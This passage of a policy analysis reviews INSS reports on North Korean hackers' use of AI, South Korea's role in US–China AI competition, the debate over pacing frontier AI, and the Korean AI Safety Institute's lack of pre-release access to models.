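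Microsoft's and Genians' evidence seems largely independent. Microsoft followed eight groups across many operations, while Genians worked from the logs of one group's servers. But Genians traced some of Kimsuky's activity through a GitHub account from a campaign that another security company, Fortinet, had disclosed in April. Microsoft also explained in *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) that its partnership with OpenAI extends to security, so a later finding from Microsoft or OpenAI might rest partly on information from the other.

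Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*, reports a separate finding by Google that suspected North Korean hackers broke into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe, using AI to deceive people and exploiting AI coding assistants to distribute malware. This supports the general claim that AI has spread among North Korean hackers, but it does not confirm what Genians found on Kimsuky's servers, and no other company appears to have done so. The pseudonymous newsletter writer cyberwarrior76, in *THE OFFLINE TURN*, treats Genians' finding as credible but uncorroborated, which seems right. The public record on Kimsuky's AI use already relied on Genians, which was also the source for Bloomberg's *North Korean Hackers Used ChatGPT to Help Forge Deepfake ID* (2025), about a fake South Korean military card.

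News coverage makes the evidence look broader than it is. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026) summarizes the Genians report and says only that the tools "could" help automate attacks. OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), another partly AI-generated entry in its incident database, is based on the same report but describes the automation as already happening. It also lists GPT-4 among the models involved, probably by confusing it with GPT4All, one of the programs Kimsuky had on its servers for running models. Seoul Shinmun's October article about eight North Korean groups likewise summarizes Microsoft's analysis and adds no investigation of its own.

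INSS's study may draw partly on analyses by Microsoft and Genians. It reached the press 18 days after Microsoft's and three months after Genians's, and a researcher writing about North Korean hackers that autumn would have had good reason to use both. If INSS did, its agreement with them does not further confirm that the hackers use AI routinely. The study would add evidence of its own only if it included cases from the NIS or from South Korean victims that the companies had not seen.

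## Policy comparison and trade data on South Korea's place in US–China AI competition

South Korea's trade figures and AI laws are public, as are most of the statements that Washington and Beijing make about AI, so INSS has to infer less when it writes about policy than about North Korean drones or hackers. The institute's November 2026 report on pacing AI is mainly about what South Korea could persuade other governments and companies to do, which is harder to judge.

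### Earlier advice from Yoon and Kim

Yoon's 2024 essay also describes how the United States justified trade controls on AI on national security grounds. Washington was recruiting allies against China, promoting its own technical standards and restricting exports of Nvidia and AMD chips. It also planned to limit American companies' sales of cloud services to Chinese AI firms, which might otherwise have rented the computing power they could not buy. Yoon concludes that Seoul should strengthen its "AI sovereignty", and defines technology sovereignty as access to the core technology a country needs to keep innovating.

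In a commentary on the US Defense Department's AI strategy, So Jeong Kim calls for a South Korean defence AI strategy. Kim also recommends that the government invest in AI talent and help set ethical standards for military AI in international forums.

South Korea has done some of what Kim wanted. Suon Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, reports that the defence ministry created a deputy minister's post and a planning bureau for AI in January 2026. It also quadrupled a budget for uses such as AI-based command and target identification, to 142.7 billion won. The National Assembly was supposed to pass a defence AI law by mid-year, but the ministry was apparently still working towards one in September, according to Oh (2026), in *국방부, '소버린 AI'·국방AI법으로 신뢰 기반 구축 나선다*.

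Around mid-2025, Kim and Sunha Bae wrote *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The essay covers chip controls and safety testing. Bae and Kim warn that US export rules can cover foreign products that use American technology, which puts indirect pressure on South Korea's chipmakers that could also disrupt the country's own supply of advanced chips.

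Bae and Kim found South Korea's institutions weak on security. The AI Basic Act, the country's main AI law, excludes defence and national security, and the AI Safety Institute had only 14 staff for work that ranged from testing models to international cooperation. The government had begun to coordinate its response in March 2025, when officials from seven agencies held the first meeting of the National AI Security Consultative Group. Bae and Kim proposed a separate body for national security threats and an active part in the safety assessments that the United States and Britain lead. Less than two years later, INSS reported that even Britain had trouble getting access to new models.

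### Pacing and the oversight gap

INSS published the Strategic Report "AI 속도조절 논의 현황과 대응 방안" ("The Debate on Pacing AI and Options for a Response") on 23 November 2026. This account relies on Park's article, not on the INSS text.

INSS defines pacing as a policy of adjusting the speed at which companies develop and deploy frontier AI to match society's capacity to assess and control the risks. It aims to narrow the "oversight gap" (감독 격차) that opens when AI's abilities grow faster than people's ability to evaluate and control it. According to INSS, the debate took off in July 2026 with *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay about pacing on 12 September, and the heads of rival companies agreed.

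South Korea's government has chosen to narrow the gap by speeding up testing rather than slowing the development of models. Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon wrote on 16 September that the country could not risk slowing down and needed "speed responsibility" (속도책임) instead, according to Ahn (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*. Bae argued that slowing down means something different for a country that already leads than for one trying to catch up.

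This position leaves open what should happen if the testers cannot keep up. Under INSS's definition, developers would then have to wait. Bae promised "brakes" that work but did not say when the government would use them, and Park notes that the government has yet to set criteria for different levels of risk.

### Why INSS expects no US–China agreement

INSS thinks an international agreement on pacing is unlikely. President Trump has dismissed AI safety concerns as a "scam", and China has rejected pacing as the leading country's attempt to make its advantage permanent. At their September summit, the two governments agreed only to set up a channel for communicating about AI accidents. Neither joined the 22 September statement by leaders of 21 middle powers or the "Paris Declaration" of 9 November.

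The summit is better evidence than the rhetoric, since leaders often abandon a slogan when a deal suits them. The two sides could have gone further in September but did not. Still, governments that set up a channel for AI accidents presumably believe serious ones could happen, and a bad accident might change their minds about pacing. INSS's forecast is reasonable for the near future but covers little of what would follow such an accident.

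An agreement without the United States and China would achieve little. Lim Jong-in estimated at a roundtable that the United States has 50% of the world's capacity to develop frontier models, China 40% and everyone else 10% (Nam, 2026, *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity*). These round numbers are one expert's guess, but even if the other countries' share were 20%, a slowdown by all the middle powers would have little effect on the frontier.

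Lim also put China at about 90% of the American level. If that is right, it helps explain why neither government wants to pause first. American officials would worry that they could lose the lead by pausing for a few months, and Chinese officials would worry that the United States was asking for a pause just as China was catching up.

### Memory chips, transformers and an unfinished building boom

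South Korea has a large stake in how fast American companies build data centres. Its chipmakers sell them high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that pass data to an AI processor very quickly. INSS notes that these sales have grown. South Korea is also the largest foreign supplier of large power transformers to the United States, by the value of imports in 2026. Data centres need these transformers to draw electricity from the grid at a usable voltage. South Korea's three main makers of power equipment had unfilled orders worth more than 32 trillion won in the first quarter of 2026.

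These figures show strong demand, but it may not all come from AI. Power companies also buy transformers to replace old ones and to connect new power stations, and Park does not say how much of the backlog comes from data centres. The lead is also only among importers, so it does not account for what American factories make for their own market.

To show the risk of a slowdown, INSS cites an estimate that construction has begun on about 35% of the 400 gigawatts (GW) of data centres planned in the United States. Companies can still postpone or cancel the other 65%, and South Korean suppliers would lose future orders if they did.

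Even the 35% seems too high. It would mean that 140 GW is under construction at once, more than a quarter of average US electricity demand. The estimate may include a site's full planned capacity as soon as work begins on its first building. If so, the true share is lower, and South Korean companies depend even more on unbuilt projects.

INSS also cites a fall in South Korea's KOSPI index, which dropped 5.28% to close at 5,383.80 on 5 November, just after the US midterm elections. This is weak evidence about pacing, because share prices fall for many reasons and Park reports nothing that links that day's losses to expectations about AI rules.

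The same trade gives Seoul leverage and makes it vulnerable. When American companies are building data centers quickly, a late delivery of memory or transformers holds up expensive projects, so they have reason to keep South Korean suppliers happy. They need fewer parts and can bargain harder when they cut back. South Korea's leverage would therefore be weakest if governments agreed to slow AI down by limiting construction, even though Seoul would most want a say in the details of such an agreement.

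The effect of an AI slowdown on demand for South Korean chips depends largely on what companies slow down. In Ahn, Choi and Seo (2026), *美서 불붙인 'AI 감속론'…韓 "영향 제한적, 기회·장벽 공존"*, two Korea University professors disagree about this effect. Lee Seong-yeop thinks weaker competition could reduce demand for data centres and therefore for HBM. Choi Byung-ho doesn't expect demand to fall, because research into keeping models under control also takes enormous computing power, and thinks South Korean companies might sell more.

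Both could be right about different policies. A cap on the computing power used in training would hurt memory sales directly. A rule that developers must wait months between finishing a model and releasing it might barely affect sales, since developers could use the same processors for testing while they wait. INSS's definition of pacing covers development as well as deployment, so it includes both kinds of rule. An estimate of what pacing would cost South Korea would have to treat the two separately.

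### Forty-two models, none before release

INSS considers South Korea's access to evaluation a greater weakness than its dependence on American investment. The AI Safety Institute has evaluated 42 South Korean and foreign models, but none before its release. Testers who find a dangerous ability before release can ask the developer to fix it or delay the release, while those who find it afterwards can mostly just warn people who already have the model.

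The count of 42 is a poor measure of the quality of the work, because a thorough search for dangerous abilities can take a team weeks, while a standard set of questions takes much less time. Outsiders could not compare the institute's work with that of its foreign counterparts because it kept its results private after it opened in November 2024. The institute decided in June 2026 to start publishing them gradually, according to Lee (2026) in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*.

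The institute has other priorities. Four days before the INSS report appeared, its director, Kim Myung-joo, told Kim Dong-won that ordinary people should be able to feel the benefits of its safety work and that they need somewhere to take new worries about AI. This is a sensible aim for a public body, but it would compete for staff with testing unreleased frontier models.

Skill alone might not be enough to get the institute into pre-release evaluations. INSS reports that even Britain's AI Security Institute had no part in the pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give the British institute new models until the US government had finished its own review. Park does not say that this request was why Britain missed the Mythos evaluation, though that is an obvious possibility.

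South Korea can hire and train more expert testers, but they will not help much if the White House decides which foreign governments see a model and has not granted South Korea access. The British case suggests that permission is now a greater obstacle than expertise, at least for the most capable American models. However, one missed test does not establish a general rule, and allies could still have time to run their own tests before release if the US review ended early enough.

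Chinese models do not solve the problem. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the institute can test the model without permission, but by then it has already been released. Even testing after release may become harder. Kim Sun-min (2026) reports in *'미중 AI 패권전쟁' 불붙었다···고래 싸움에 낀 한국의 선택은* that China has discussed limiting the supply of its AI models abroad.

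### Conditional influence and the three proposals

INSS argues that South Korea should seek "conditional influence" (조건적 영향력). The country cannot decide how fast AI develops or block an agreement that others reach. But INSS argues that it could use its place in the supply chain and its cooperation on evaluation to affect the terms on which others carry out an agreement and the standards they use to manage risk. For example, if the United States and its allies agreed to test every model above a certain level of ability, Seoul could not stop the agreement or choose the level, but it might persuade them to include tests in Korean or to share the results with suppliers' governments.

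INSS proposes that South Korea begin by setting its own principles on pace, including evaluation criteria for each level of risk. The government can do this without foreign permission, and doing so would fill the gap in "speed responsibility". The government would have to specify which abilities put a model in a higher risk category, who tests for them, and what a developer must do if a model has them.

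The existing legal categories, which include one for AI in sensitive uses and another based on the amount of computing involved, may not help much. Choi Dae-seon of Soongsil University argued at a National AI Strategy Committee seminar on 1 October that they do not capture the risks of frontier AI, whose uses are broad and hard to predict. Seo (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*, also quotes Kim Sung-hoon, head of the AI company Upstage, who wants the country to develop self-improving AI before it considers slowing down. Criteria that took effect only at release might meet less resistance, since Kim Dong-won found in September that South Korean companies and academics preferred stronger safeguards on product launch and use over slower development.

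INSS also recommends that South Korea and the United States assess cyber threats jointly, as allies. This is the most promising of the three proposals for getting access to models, because it goes through the government that controls that access. It also avoids the argument over safety, since White House officials care enough about cyber risks to want the first look at new models, even if Trump calls safety concerns a scam. South Korea has long experience of North Korean hacking and could offer evidence that American testers lack. INSS has an institutional interest in this proposal, because Bae and Kim identify its sponsor, the NIS, as the lead coordinating agency for AI security, and the NIS would probably have a large role in any joint assessment.

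Finally, Park proposes that South Korea work with the European Union and with other countries that control bottlenecks in the supply chain. Park names none of these countries, but Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced processors, and Japan, which supplies chipmaking materials, are likely candidates. Several suppliers acting together would be harder to replace than South Korea alone, and the EU can set conditions for selling AI in its large market. But these governments want different things. Taiwan and Japan rely on the United States for their defence, as South Korea does, and would hesitate to use exports against it.

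### Whether chips can buy a look at new models

A supplier has leverage if its customers cannot easily buy elsewhere and it can afford to stop selling to them. South Korea is much stronger on the first point. Two of the three leading makers of HBM, SK hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and customers could not replace them quickly. But a threat by Seoul to hold back exports is not very believable, because doing so would damage its own largest companies, help their American competitor Micron, and risk retaliation from Washington. Washington could use the export rules that Bae and Kim describe, because South Korean chip plants use American technology.

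The companies that buy South Korea's memory chips and transformers also cannot give its testers access to unreleased models. Nvidia and other chip designers buy the memory, while power companies and data centre builders buy the transformers. AI developers and the White House can provide that access, so South Korea would have to persuade American officials to trade it for reliable deliveries to other companies.

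Events in 2026 suggest that US officials do not readily make exceptions for suppliers. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including those living in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which it had released 72 hours earlier. The order also covered citizens of allies that supply the hardware. Choi Eun-soo (2026), in *국가 안보가 된 AI, 통제와 혁신의 기로에 서다*, describes it as unprecedented. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. The episode concerned public use, not testing, but it shows how little weight South Korea's exports carried when Washington saw an urgent security risk.

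Sung-han Kim (2026) is more optimistic about what those exports are worth, arguing in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* that success in AI now depends on putting it to use and that South Korea's chips, factories and digital infrastructure make it a pivotal partner for the United States. If American officials agree, Seoul could ask for a place in evaluations as part of a wider deal. Without threatening anyone, it could offer earlier delivery of transformers, which would be valuable to American buyers because so many orders are waiting. The government would first have to persuade private manufacturers to reorder their queues, and perhaps compensate customers whose deliveries were delayed as a result.

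Britain built its reputation in AI testing by hiring people who could find problems in models, which gave developers a reason to grant them access, rather than by supplying memory or transformers. South Korea could do the same in areas where it has an advantage. Kang Ba-rom of Selectstar, a South Korean company that tests AI, suggested in September that the country develop test data that reflect its language, culture and industries and are compatible with international standards. A developer that wants South Korean customers might well find such tests useful. They would not override a request from the White House, but they would give Anthropic or OpenAI a reason to ask for South Korea's inclusion. On this view, South Korea's strength as a supplier can help it get a meeting about access, but its testing skill would make granting access worthwhile for a developer.

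### Safety rules as a barrier to newcomers

INSS also reports a concern that pacing could protect the companies already ahead. Strict safety standards raise the cost of entering the market, so competitors may see them as a way for the leaders to keep their lead. A South Korean model developer made the same point to Ahn, Choi and Seo. If the frontier companies write the standards and the rest of the world adopts them, later entrants will have to meet requirements that suit the leaders' models and budgets.

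The concern is reasonable even if the leaders are sincere about safety. A large company can spread the cost of a testing team over many customers, while a start-up may have to pay for similar tests out of its first investment. The leaders also know their own models best and will naturally propose tests that those models can pass.

Lee Seong-yeop thinks a slowdown might instead give South Korean developers a chance to narrow the gap, since their models have not reached the level that worries the American companies. The result depends on which developers the rules cover. If the rules applied only to models with dangerous abilities, most South Korean developers could keep working while the leaders waited. If every developer had to pass the same tests, the cost would affect South Korean companies much more than the leaders.

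INSS's proposal to set criteria by level of risk could therefore protect smaller companies as well as the public. The exemption would shrink as their models improved, and a South Korean company that reached the frontier would have to wait for its tests like any other. Upstage's Kim would presumably object, since the company wants to catch up first. But if the government exempted South Korean companies at that point, it would find it hard to justify asking American companies to accept South Korean standards.
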